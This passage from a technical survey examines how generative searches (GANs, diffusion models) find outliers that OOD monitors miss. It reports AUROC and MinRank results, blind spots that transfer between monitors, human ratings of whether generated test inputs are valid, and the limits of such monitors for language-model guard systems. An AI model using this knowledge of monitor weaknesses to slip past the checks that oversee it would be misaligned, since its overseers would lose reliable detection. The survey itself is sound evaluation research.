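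The table gives the AUROC on real outliers, after a norm-bounded attack with a radius of 0.01, and after the GAN search.

| Monitor | SVHN, real | SVHN, perturbed | SVHN, GAN search | CelebA, real | CelebA, perturbed | CelebA, GAN search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAE | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.005 | 0.874 | 0.803 | 0.098 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.515 | 0.939 | 0.852 | 0.570 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.425 | 0.986 | 0.952 | 0.631 |
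| CEDA | 0.987 | 0.690 | 0.435 | 0.981 | 0.878 | 0.636 |
| SSD | 0.989 | 0.199 | 0.479 | 0.780 | 0.231 | 0.288 |
| MD | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.169 | 0.796 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.096 | 0.488 | 0.882 | 0.007 | 0.145 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.771 |
| OE | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.620 | 0.992 | 0.593 | 0.736 |
| ROWL | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.659 | 0.991 | 0.809 | 0.559 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.463 | 0.484 |

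ATOM and CSI are almost equal on real house numbers. Perturbation lowers ATOM's AUROC only from 0.996 to 0.992, but the GAN search lowers it to 0.616. CSI's AUROC falls to 0.630 under perturbation and only to 0.893 under the GAN search. A developer who ran only one of these tests would therefore choose ATOM after perturbation but CSI after the GAN search. On faces, however, ATOM does better than CSI in both tests.

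The five-setting affine search was also surprisingly effective. It reduced ACET's AUROC on faces from 0.986 to 0.593, although ACET trains on perturbed images and kept an AUROC of 0.952 in the perturbation test. GOOD and CEDA, which Yoon and colleagues also class as trained against perturbation, did badly too. CSI kept 0.940 on house numbers and 0.892 on faces, probably because its training already uses transformations similar to the affine and colour models. Its scores may therefore reflect the overlap between training and test more than general robustness.

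Yoon and colleagues also report the single worst image, which they measure with MinRank. This is the number of inliers, out of 10,000, that score lower than the most familiar-looking outlier found in a run of 1,000 chains. An ideal monitor has a MinRank of 10,000. On house numbers, CSI has a MinRank of 6,866, so a threshold low enough to flag that outlier would also flag the other 3,134 inliers, a false positive rate of 31%. For ATOM, with a MinRank of 1,522, the rate would be 85%.

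Some of this weakness is visible without any search. ATOM's MinRank on the real house numbers in the test set is 6,203, so catching all of them would mean flagging 38% of inliers. In one case, the search did worse than the existing data. SNGP's MinRank on faces is 8 for real photographs and 13 after the search, so at least one real photograph got a lower outlier score than any image the search found.

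MinRank can also distinguish monitors with similar AUROCs. On house numbers after the GAN search, ACET and CEDA have AUROCs of 0.425 and 0.435, but ACET's MinRank is 1,304 and CEDA's is 0. A MinRank of 0 means that CEDA scored at least one outlier as more familiar than every inlier in the test set.

### Blind spots and their transfer between monitors

The worst-case images show what a monitor relies on. MD confidently accepted pink or cyan images regardless of their content, and it had the lowest AUROC of the eleven monitors under the colour search on both collections. ACET tended to accept generated faces with a particular expression, and SSD consistently accepted pictures of blond white women. Developers can use these findings, for example by collecting more outliers like those the monitor accepted. A norm-bounded test typically produces an image with a faint pattern, which reveals much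 less about what the monitor relies on.

Yoon and colleagues tested each monitor on the worst-case images found for the others. Monitors of similar design were the most likely to miss the same images. GOOD, ACET, CEDA and OE, which all use a classifier's confidence, tended to accept one another's worst-case images. NAE and MD accepted images found for many other monitors. But OE and CSI, which work quite differently, each flagged the other's worst-case images.

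This suggests that a combination of dissimilar monitors would be harder to fool, but the experiment does not establish it, because a search aimed at the combination might find images that both monitors accept. Transfer between classifiers was also only moderate in the experiments of Song and colleagues. When valid images were made to fool one digit classifier, five others still labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly.

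### Whether the search adds information

If a monitor's result in the GAN search were predictable from cheaper tests, there would be little reason to run it. Rank correlation is one way to check. It compares the order in which two tests place the monitors, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Yoon and colleagues do not report it, so the figures below are a new calculation from the table above. For n monitors without ties,

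ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) ),

where d is the difference between a monitor's two ranks. For perturbation against the GAN search on house numbers, n is 11 and the squared differences add up to 240, so ρ = 1 − 1,440/1,320 ≈ −0.09.

| Tests compared | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation and GAN search | −0.09 | 0.75 |
| Real outliers and GAN search | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Real outliers and perturbation | −0.28 | 0.71 |

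The perturbation test doesn't predict which monitors will do well in the GAN search when the outliers are house numbers, but it predicts their order fairly well when the outliers are faces. The claim that generative search reveals something perturbation misses therefore has good support from the house-number results and weak support from the face results.

On both collections, the monitors' ranking on real outliers predicts their ranking under the GAN search well. The search changes the scores more than the ranking, so a developer who only wants to choose among several monitors would usually make a similar choice without it. The search is much more useful for finding out how badly a monitor can fail. On house numbers, MD, SNGP, ATOM, OE, ROWL and CSI all score between 0.993 and 0.998 on real outliers, but between 0.169 and 0.893 after the search.

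MD is the main exception among these six, dropping from the middle of the ranking to second-last. It probably dropped because it was tuned with 1,000 real house numbers, which inflated its result in the ordinary test.

The ranking after the GAN search also depends on which outliers are used. Between house numbers and faces, the rank correlation is 0.44 for the GAN results and 0.86 for the perturbation results. A good result with one generator is therefore a fairly poor guide to the result with another, even when both use the same method.

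Eleven monitors are too few to estimate correlations precisely. The correlation of −0.09 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.65 to 0.55, and leaving out NAE alone changes it to 0.10. Several of the AUROCs on real house numbers differ by only 0.001, so part of their order may be due to chance.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The perturbation test in this experiment was weak, with a radius of only 0.01 and a 20,000-step search that used no gradients. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with access to gradients should be stronger. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a stronger attack, which reduced ATOM's score to 0.447. They also used different outliers and retrained the monitor, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the easy test probably explains much of ATOM's 0.992 in this experiment. A stronger attack would lower the perturbation scores and might change the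 monitors' ranking and the correlations.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the generator. The table compares real outliers with the worst generated ones, but has no figures for randomly generated outliers or for the worst of 2,000 random ones. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the guided search, how much from taking the lowest of many scores, and how much from small flaws in generated images that affect the monitor.

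When sampled at random, the StyleGAN2 generators produced images of house numbers and faces that Yoon and colleagues found almost indistinguishable from real ones, but during the search the generators sometimes produced images that looked like noise. This happens because the search favours low scores, even when they come from codes that the generator handles badly. Yoon and colleagues found no way to prevent this and kept the images, reasoning that noise is certainly not an inlier. They are right that a detector that accepts noise has missed an outlier. However, such an image is no more plausible than a perturbed photograph, so it isn't evidence that the test is more realistic. They do not say how many of the 5,000 images looked like noise.

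All the images were 32 by 32 pixels. House numbers and faces are very unlike the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so it is easy to be sure that a generated image is an outlier. With near outliers, such as CIFAR-100 photographs, the generator could easily produce an image that belongs to a CIFAR-10 class, and somebody would have to check for that.

### How large a failure the search can miss

Yoon and colleagues state that even a perfect result would not guarantee that a monitor can detect every outlier. Even within the variation model, the search can fail to find outliers that the monitor misses. A Metropolis-Hastings chain will eventually visit every region of the code space, but the theory gives no useful bound on how long that takes.

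Independent random draws give an idea of the scale. Suppose that the codes which produce a miss make up a fraction q of the code space. The probability that N independent draws all avoid them is

(1 − q)ᴺ ≈ exp(−qN).

Ten million draws, as many as the steps in each of these searches, would miss a region with q = 10⁻⁸ with probability exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90. They would miss a region ten times larger 37% of the time, and would almost never miss one a hundred times larger. Finding the smallest of these regions with 95% probability would take about 300 million draws. Yet a service that received a billion inputs distributed like the generator's outputs would receive about ten from that region.

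A guided search can do much better than independent draws if the monitor's score falls gradually toward the region, because the chain tends to follow the slope. If the region is an isolated dip with no slope around it, the guidance does not help, and the chain may do worse than independent draws because successive codes are related and explore less of the space.

The search settings favour broad exploration. Each proposed step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 64 code numbers, so a typical step is about 0.8 on a sphere of radius 1. Steps this large let the search cross the code space easily but make it hard to converge on a very narrow minimum.

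### Later searches with GANs and diffusion models

In *Fooling machine learning models*, Hu and Pang (2025) avoided training a generator for the purpose by using StyleGAN generators of human and cartoon faces. They searched for faces that a classifier would assign to a chosen class, such as "airplane". The classifiers recognised CIFAR-10 classes or German traffic signs, so every face was clearly an outlier. The search succeeded in over 97% of attempts on average when it could use the classifier's gradients, and in at least 62% when it could use only the outputs. These figures are for classifiers without a monitor, but Hu and Pang also report that their images got past the monitors ODIN, outlier exposure and ATOM. This result agrees with the low scores of outlier exposure and ATOM in Evaluation-via-Generation, although it comes from a different search and different faces.

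Newer work mostly uses diffusion models, which start from random noise, usually with a text description, and remove the noise step by step until an image appears. *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used one such model, Stable Diffusion, to search for images of ordinary objects that an ImageNet classifier gets wrong. The search keeps the random noise fixed and adjusts the embedding of a single word in the description, such as "broccoli", for 20 steps, following the gradient that pushes the classifier toward an error.

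They made 200 attempts, 20 for each of ten classes, each starting from an image that the classifier labeled correctly. In 43.5% of the attempts, the search found an image that fooled the classifier and still showed the intended object. Adjusting the embedding of the whole description succeeded in 20% of attempts, and adjusting the noise in 10%. The success rate therefore differed about fourfold depending on what the search varied, even with the same generator and classifier. A monitor may pass a generative search only because the search varied the wrong things.

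The 43.5% comes from ten classes that Lin and colleagues selected because they were easy to recognise and the classifier usually got them right. They also judged the images themselves, so the figure is not a failure rate for ImageNet classifiers in general. They report that some of the results were absurd and far from natural. They describe how the method could be adapted to OOD monitors, by rewarding the search when the classifier becomes confident about an outlier, but they did not run that experiment.

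Computing time may be one reason why large diffusion-based searches against monitors are rare. A single attempt on a 128-by-128-pixel image took about a minute on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, or three seconds per step. At that speed, 10 million steps would take one card almost a year. Faster models and hardware will have reduced this time, and a search without gradients needs less computation per step, but each image still takes far more computation than a 32-by-32 image from a GAN.

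The diffusion-based tests of 2025 and 2026 have mostly examined recognition systems. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses a diffusion model to repaint parts of images into rare, difficult cases for the perception systems of self-driving cars. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) changes the wording of image descriptions and generates pictures from them. With unaltered descriptions of ImageNet classes, the recognition models' accuracy fell by no more than 1%, so the generator itself was not causing the errors. Evaluation-via-Generation lacks this kind of control. A single change of wording then caused large drops in accuracy, and a network trained on perturbed images did no better than an ordinary one. This fits the poor results of ACET and GOOD under affine changes, although neither of the newer studies tested an OOD monitor.

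Two other methods test outlier detection without a generative worst-case search. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) uses a diffusion model to insert unfamiliar objects into existing scenes and tests whether a system marks them as unknown. It aims for realistic scenes, not the worst case. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) searches for difficult cases using only real photographs. It starts with a large image collection, removes the 1,000 classes that an ImageNet classifier knows, and keeps the pictures about which the classifier is still highly confident. People then select the best of these by hand to form the test set, ImageNet-O. Generator flaws cannot cause failures on ImageNet-O, but Lin and colleagues point out that this kind of filtering can find only failures that somebody has already photographed.

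### Generated outliers for training

A larger body of research uses some of the same techniques to generate outliers for training monitors rather than testing them. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) picks unusual points near the edge of the inliers' embeddings, turns them into pictures with Stable Diffusion, and trains a classifier to separate these from inliers. With 100 ImageNet classes as inliers, this gave an average AUROC of 0.920 on four collections of real outliers, compared with 0.670 for training on outliers from a GAN. The results show that better generated outliers make better training data, but the test used fixed collections, so it did not measure how the monitor would perform against a search for its worst case.

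Searches can also differ in direction. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD* (unrelated to the certified monitor of the same name), guide a diffusion model towards images that look less familiar to a classifier. This helps produce clear outliers, but a search for outliers that a monitor misses would go in the opposite direction. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) comes closer to a test. It repaints inliers into outliers and uses a monitor's score to keep them near the boundary, where the monitor is most likely to be wrong. However, it uses these images to fine-tune a detector, not to measure how often one fails.

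A monitor trained on one generator's outliers should be tested on outliers from a different generator. Otherwise it may do well because it has learned the first generator's style, much as CSI probably benefited from training on rotated and recoloured images.

A generated outlier may really be an inlier, so a monitor's apparent miss in a test may not be an error. Research on training monitors with generated outliers has also met this problem. *Bad-OOD* reports that diffusion models often produce outliers so close to the inliers that the two may overlap, or so far away that they look unrealistic, and that training on either kind makes the monitor worse.

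## Human judgements of whether generated test inputs are valid

Generative search has an advantage over small perturbations only if the inputs it finds are plausible, which people can judge by looking at them. Most of the evidence comes from software testing, where researchers generate images that make a classifier fail and then ask crowd workers what the images show. These studies test image classifiers and self-driving software rather than OOD monitors, but many of their searches resemble Evaluation-via-Generation.

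A valid test input has to be recognisable and keep its intended label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined the two conditions separately. It counted an image as recognisable if people could give it some label from the system's domain, such as any digit from 0 to 9. A recognisable image can still have lost its intended label, for example if the search has turned a 5 into a clear 6 and the classifier is right to answer "6". The equivalent for an OOD monitor is a generated outlier that has become an inlier.

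### Five generators and 220 raters

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators against classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet photographs. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. All except DeepJanus, which has no ImageNet version, also produced 20 for ImageNet. Every MNIST and SVHN image was supposed to show a 5, and every ImageNet image a pizza. A total of 220 crowd workers took part, with two judging each image.

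The table gives the percentage of images that the two raters recognised, excluding those on which they disagreed. "Label kept" is the percentage of recognisable images that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST: recognisable | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: recognisable | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: recognisable | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels (patches, lighting) | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
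| DLFuzz | Pixels (slight noise) | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | Code of a generative model | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a GAN | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | Curves of a vector drawing | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

Images that no longer matched their original label were a bigger problem than unrecognisable ones. Sinvad's house-number images are an extreme case. The raters agreed on 74 of the 100 images and recognised 67 of them, but only about six still showed a 5. The classifier may well have been right about many of the others.

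These results count against the claim that generative search is the more realistic test. DLFuzz, which only adds noise to existing pictures, had the highest or joint-highest share of recognisable inputs on all three datasets. However, it cannot produce new pictures, and producing them is the main reason for using a generative model. It is also not strictly norm-bounded, because it doesn't limit the total change and many small changes can add up.

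That may be one reason half of DLFuzz's recognisable house numbers no longer looked like a 5. Another is that the originals are small and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit. Ratings of unaltered house numbers would help separate the two explanations.

### Automated checks compared with people

Asking people whether each image is valid is slow, so testers often use an automated check instead. Riccio and Tonella compared their raters' judgements with the results of two such checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both are themselves OOD monitors, since they train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training data and, like the monitor NAE, reject images that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

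On average the checks agreed with the raters 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But most of the images were recognisable, so a check that accepted everything would have done better. The raters agreed on 914 images and recognised 819 of them, or 90%. Pooling the published counts gives these figures:

| Check | Unrecognisable images rejected (of 95) | Recognisable images rejected (of 819) | Agreement with raters |
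|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 40 | 216 | 70% |
| SelfOracle | 29 | 107 | 81% |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |

On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, both checks accepted all 18 images that the raters could not recognise, and each rejected at least 60 of the 75 that the raters could. DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some digits almost completely white or black, and an autoencoder can probably rebuild a nearly uniform image easily. Faint noise on a black background hardly bothers people, but it is unlike anything in the training data. On ImageNet, both checks accepted every image, including some generated by Sinvad that the raters saw as meaningless patchworks.

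A tester who used such a check to choose inputs for an OOD monitor would be using one monitor to test another. Yoon and colleagues found that monitors of similar design tend to miss the same images, so the check and the monitor might miss the same inputs.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) introduced DAIV in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They used it, without human raters, to examine three test generators on eight networks. It rejected 42% of the generated tests on average, and all of the tests from one generator, DeepConcolic.

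Dola and colleagues were mainly concerned about coverage. In ordinary software, coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run, and invalid inputs mostly reach only error-handling code. A neural network has no separate part for errors. Its neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level on at least one test, and a meaningless image can raise it as easily as a valid one. In one network of 52 neurons, the first 100 accepted tests from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, and adding 100 rejected tests raised this to 42. Across all the networks, generators and coverage measures, the rejected tests reached at least as much coverage as the accepted ones 72% of the time. A tester who aims for high coverage may therefore collect invalid inputs.

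The 42% is probably too high by human standards. In the 2022 study, raters agreed on 99 DLFuzz digits and recognised all of them, but DAIV rejected 59. Some of the coverage that Dola and colleagues attribute to invalid tests may therefore come from images that people would accept.

### Comparing kinds of generative model

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to variational autoencoders, GANs and a diffusion model (Stable Diffusion). For each generator and task, they made 100 starting images and kept those that the classifier got right. A genetic algorithm then altered the images' codes for up to 250 rounds, keeping the codes that brought the classifier closest to an error, and stopped at the first error. They recruited 364 raters, two for each image.

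The table shows the results for GANs and the diffusion model with the larger of two search steps. Images on which the raters disagreed count here as not recognisable, so the shares are not comparable with the 2022 shares.

| Task | GAN: failures found | Recognisable | Label also kept | Diffusion: failures found | Recognisable | Label also kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96 | 67 | 42 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
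| House numbers | 83 | 30 | 15 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69 | 22 | 5 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 85 | 71 | 23 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 99 | 86 | 44 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The diffusion model did much better on photographs and worse on digits. The searches, including those that used autoencoders, recorded 1,104 failures at this step size, and 363 of them (33%) were valid test inputs. The rest were images that had changed class, that the raters could not recognise, or that they disagreed about.

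Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that making the search steps ten times larger produced worse images. For teddy bears, the share of recognisable images rose with all three kinds of model. They partly credit a rule that kept every code within the range the generator normally uses, which their preliminary experiments suggested was essential.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested a stronger restriction of this kind. A StyleGAN generator turns its code into an intermediate vector w, and they pulled w towards its average w̄:

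w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

The restriction has no effect at ψ = 1, and smaller values give more typical but less varied images. Two raters judged 25 failure-inducing images per setting. For handwritten digits, the number of valid images rose from 11 at ψ = 1 to 20 at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 17 at ψ = 0.5. For CIFAR-10, it rose from 13 at ψ = 1 to 17 at ψ = 0.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The restriction also shrinks the variation model, and the valid digits were less varied at ψ = 0.6 than at ψ = 1.

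Two other recent methods report better ratings. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language and diffusion models to alter existing images, and crowd workers found that only one of 300 altered ImageNet images no longer matched its label. However, those 300 were a random sample of everything the method generated, while the studies above rated only images that had fooled a classifier. In DILLEMA's driving scenes, the road was preserved in 98.9% of the images that raters agreed on. Pedestrians were preserved in 84.6%, but that figure is based on only 13 images.

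In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) ask raters for a realism score as well as a label, because a cartoon can show a recognisable object and still be a poor test input. They report that people rated their images as up to 90% more realistic than those of existing methods.

### Better systems have less valid failures

The quality of the system under test also affects how many of its failures are valid. In an earlier experiment, Riccio and Tonella (2020) trained a good digit classifier, with 99.1% accuracy, and a poor one, with 84.3%. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* reports the experiment and introduces DeepJanus, the tool that altered the curves of handwritten digits until each classifier made a mistake. Twenty crowd workers then tried to identify the digits in 90 of the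 resulting images per classifier. They recognised the intended digit in 82 of the images that fooled the poor classifier, but in only 69 of those that fooled the good one. They were also much less confident about the valid images from the good classifier than about those from the poor one.

The difference was far larger for self-driving software in a simulator. Here a road counted as valid if its tightest bend met the American design guideline for the car's speed. DeepJanus found 229 roads on which the poor system left its lane, and 56 of them were valid. It found 142 such roads for the good system, and one of them was valid.

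Riccio and Tonella see this as a point in the better system's favour, since it fails only on inputs that nobody would expect it to handle. The evidence is limited, because they used one generator and two pairs of systems, and only one person judged each digit. But there is a good reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, including with OOD monitors.

A weak monitor accepts many plausible outliers, so a search soon finds one. Developers who improve the monitor tend to remove these misses first, because they collect plausible outliers for training and tuning. The remaining misses are more likely to come from unusual codes, where the generator also makes its worst images. A search that continues to minimize the score will eventually reach these codes.

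Suppose that 1% of a generator's outputs are unrecognisable and that two monitors each accept 20% of these. Monitor A also accepts 5% of the recognisable outliers, and monitor B accepts 0.05%. The recognisable share of the outputs that each monitor accepts is then

A: 0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.2) ≈ 96%,

B: 0.99 × 0.0005 / (0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.2) ≈ 20%.

If a tester draws 2,000 outputs at random from the same generator for each monitor, B has about a 99% chance of accepting at least one, and A is almost certain to. A test that records only whether there was a miss would therefore give nearly the same result for both monitors, although A accepts a hundred times as many recognisable outliers. If people removed the unrecognisable outputs first, the test would find a miss for B in about 63% of runs and for A in practically all of them.

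Label loss damages a comparison more than unrecognisable images do, because a monitor that accepts an unrecognisable image has at least missed a real outlier. If the generator sometimes produces an inlier instead, a perfect monitor will accept it, and the test will wrongly count a miss. All of a perfect monitor's recorded misses would be errors in the test. The problem is most serious with near outliers.

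Testers could deal with both problems by having people rate a sample of the worst-case images for each monitor separately. Evaluation-via-Generation has eleven monitors and two outlier collections, so if people rated 100 images from the GAN search for each combination, they would judge 2,200 images, about twice as many as the raters judged in 2022. This would estimate the share of valid images for each combination to within about ten percentage points.

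### Recognisable inputs can still be rare

Raters judge the images they are given, so their answers don't show how often a system in use would receive such images. DeepJanus turned house numbers into black-and-white drawings, and raters could read most of the drawings on which they agreed, but a camera pointed at a street would hardly ever produce one. Noise like DLFuzz's is also unlikely in the field unless the camera malfunctions, as Riccio and Tonella note. A realism score doesn't measure this frequency either, because a natural-looking image may show something that never occurs.

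### Checks on generated text

Early human checks of text inputs concerned word-substitution attacks, which replace words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. In 2020 Morris and colleagues found that two such attacks often changed a sentence's meaning and that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the attacks' limits to match what human raters accepted as the same meaning, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. "Adversarial GLUE" reported in 2021 that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks either changed the meaning or also misled human annotators. Much of the apparent weakness of language classifiers therefore came from invalid test inputs.

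Recent benchmarks often give this job to language models. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a model rewrite 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, including paraphrases, misspellings and added irrelevant sentences. The rewrites were then filtered through a series of automatic checks. One check was whether the important numbers were still there. For four of the seven kinds of change, a language model also judged whether the new text entailed the original, meaning that the original must be true if the new text is.

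One-way entailment does not guarantee that the answer stays the same. "Ana bought six pens and gave two away" entails "Ana bought six pens", but the first leaves Ana with four pens and the second with six. Golsefid therefore adds a language model judge, which checks, for example, that a paraphrase has the same answer or that an added sentence is irrelevant. For problems with added conflicting instructions, this judge is the only check on meaning.

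The gates admitted 4,473 of 5,673 candidates, or 78.9%. No person checked the result, and some gates also reject text for reasons such as the wrong length, so this percentage is not a share of valid inputs like those for images. Golsefid acknowledges that the judges may be biased and recommends comparing a sample with human annotations. The strongest model tested, o4-mini, scored 0.980 on the original problems and 0.965 on paraphrases (with larger changes counting for more), so a few paraphrases with altered answers could explain the whole difference.

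Some projects include a limited human check. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) inspected about 50 groups of model-written prompt variants by hand before fixing the instructions for generating the rest.

Gates of this kind test whether the meaning has been preserved, but an OOD monitor may be meant to detect something else. The Swahili conversations of Feng and colleagues were outliers because of their language, so an English translation would pass the gate but no longer be an outlier. Human raters may not be able to help much either. Anyone can see that a house number is not an animal, but a rater would have to know what a monitor's reference data contain to tell whether a fluent conversation is unlike them.

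## Theory: which assumptions of the search fail for language model monitors

A rater has no such difficulty when the reference data is CIFAR-10, because they can check the list of ten classes to decide whether a house number belongs. Evaluation-via-Generation relies on this and several other conditions that small images happen to meet. The table lists these conditions and whether each one holds for language model monitors.

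| What the search assumes | Image experiments | Language model monitors |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary of the reference data is known | Ten classes define it | Fails unless the developer sets a boundary |
| The score measures unfamiliarity | Only roughly true | Only roughly true |
| Every generated input is an outlier | True of house numbers and faces | Fails; checks or a restricted generator partly repair it |
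| Inputs vary continuously | True | Fails; substitutes exist |
| Plausibility is separate from the monitor's score | Mostly true | Fails for perplexity, holds for Mahalanobis distance |
| Each input has one fixed score | True | Fails for sampled replies; repeated sampling repairs it |
| A miss leads to an error | True | Fails; the tester has to examine the whole system |
| The tester can read the scores | True | Holds for the developer |

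### What counts as unfamiliar

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines out-of-distribution data as any sample outside the in-distribution set. For a classifier of cats and dogs, this includes foxes, houses, and any breed missing from the training pictures. Anyone using this definition therefore has to decide how finely to divide the categories. Yoon and colleagues could skip this decision because house numbers and faces are outliers however finely animals and vehicles are divided.

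The search's formal definition of an outlier is strict, counting an input x only if the inlier distribution could never produce it, so that p_in(x) = 0. The main alternative counts x as an outlier if p_in(x) ≤ η for some small positive η. The strict definition fails for text if a language model supplies p_in, because the model gives every string of tokens some probability, so no string would be an outlier. The definition is fragile for images too. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) points out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to a collection of images makes the density positive everywhere.

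Low probability is the more workable definition, but it needs a distribution, and for a language model there are at least three candidates. The obvious one is the pretraining data, but *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes that training on web-scale text has blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *OODBench* (2026) calls outliers defined by category "empirically unverifiable" for models that handle both images and text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a toy model from scratch on simple machine-written stories. These stories should contain no misspellings, so a misspelt word should be new to the model. The same can't be assumed for a commercial model already trained on much of the web.

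The second candidate is the post-training data. Feng and colleagues use it, reasoning that guard models learn from post-training which behaviour is acceptable. The third is accepted traffic, the conversations that a service normally receives and its operator considers fine. Operators probably care most about this one, but it changes over time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that users adapt their prompts in response to a model's outputs, which changes the data on which developers train the next model.

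The choice of reference set can reverse the verdict on a single conversation. A large web crawl probably contains plenty of Swahili, MOOD's training data contain almost none, and a service in Tanzania would receive it all day. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data of their Mahalanobis monitor, the false alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. If a search had found a Swahili conversation that the monitor accepted, the tester would have counted a miss before this change and a correct decision after it. The developer can repair the assumption only by stipulating a reference set, and the test result then applies only to that set.

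### What a low score means

Even with a fixed reference set, a low score may not mean that an input is familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) divides common monitors into two families. One measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and the other measures how unsure a classifier is about which known class to choose. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

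One example is a classifier trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. Its training did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for dogs almost coincide with those for cats. A Mahalanobis monitor using these features separates dogs from the inliers with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A better score based on the same features would not help much, because they lack the necessary information. Larger models reduce the problem slowly. On a hard set of outliers for ImageNet, even a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data left an error of more than 5% that no score based on its features could remove.

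Li and colleagues also tested a language model, BART, trained on sentence pairs from Multi-NLI to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96.3% of the time. The outliers were sentence pairs from image captions and from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset. At thresholds that accept 95% of inliers, four scores based on the classifier's uncertainty accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of the caption pairs and between 82.6% and 88.4% of the Wikipedia pairs. On the captions, the monitors did no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random. A user might not want the caption pairs flagged, since they arguably pose the same task in plainer language. This concern applies less to the Wikipedia pairs, which come from a different task.

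A monitor that models the reference data directly, as perplexity does, avoids relying on a classifier but still measures the wrong quantity. If a share π of all inputs are outliers, Bayes' rule gives

p(OOD | x) = π p_out(x) / ( π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x) ).

How likely an input is to be an outlier depends on the ratio of p_out to p_in, but the monitor models only p_in. In an example from Li and colleagues, inliers follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and outliers follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor with a perfect model of the inliers scores each input by its distance from 0. It gives −2 and 2 the same score, although outliers are much more common near 2, and its AUROC is 0.855. A monitor that wrongly places the centre of the inliers at a huge negative number ranks inputs from smallest to largest. It has a worse model of the inliers but detects outliers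 better, with an AUROC of 0.921.

How unusual an input seems also depends on the level of detail the monitor models. Li and colleagues imagine reference data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A monitor that models breeds will rate every dog as far stranger than every cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals. Li and colleagues conclude that the definition of OOD is "ultimately user-defined".

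### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection to definitions that rest on low density. A density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes when somebody records the same data on a different scale. For a reversible change from x to z,

p_z(z) = p_x(x) / |dz/dx|.

If data between 0 and 1 has density p_x(x) = 2x, the density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so 0.1 looks like the outlier. If we record z = x⁴ instead, the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is 50 at the first point and about 0.6 at the second. Now 0.9 looks like the outlier, although the data are the same. With z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, so no point looks like an outlier.

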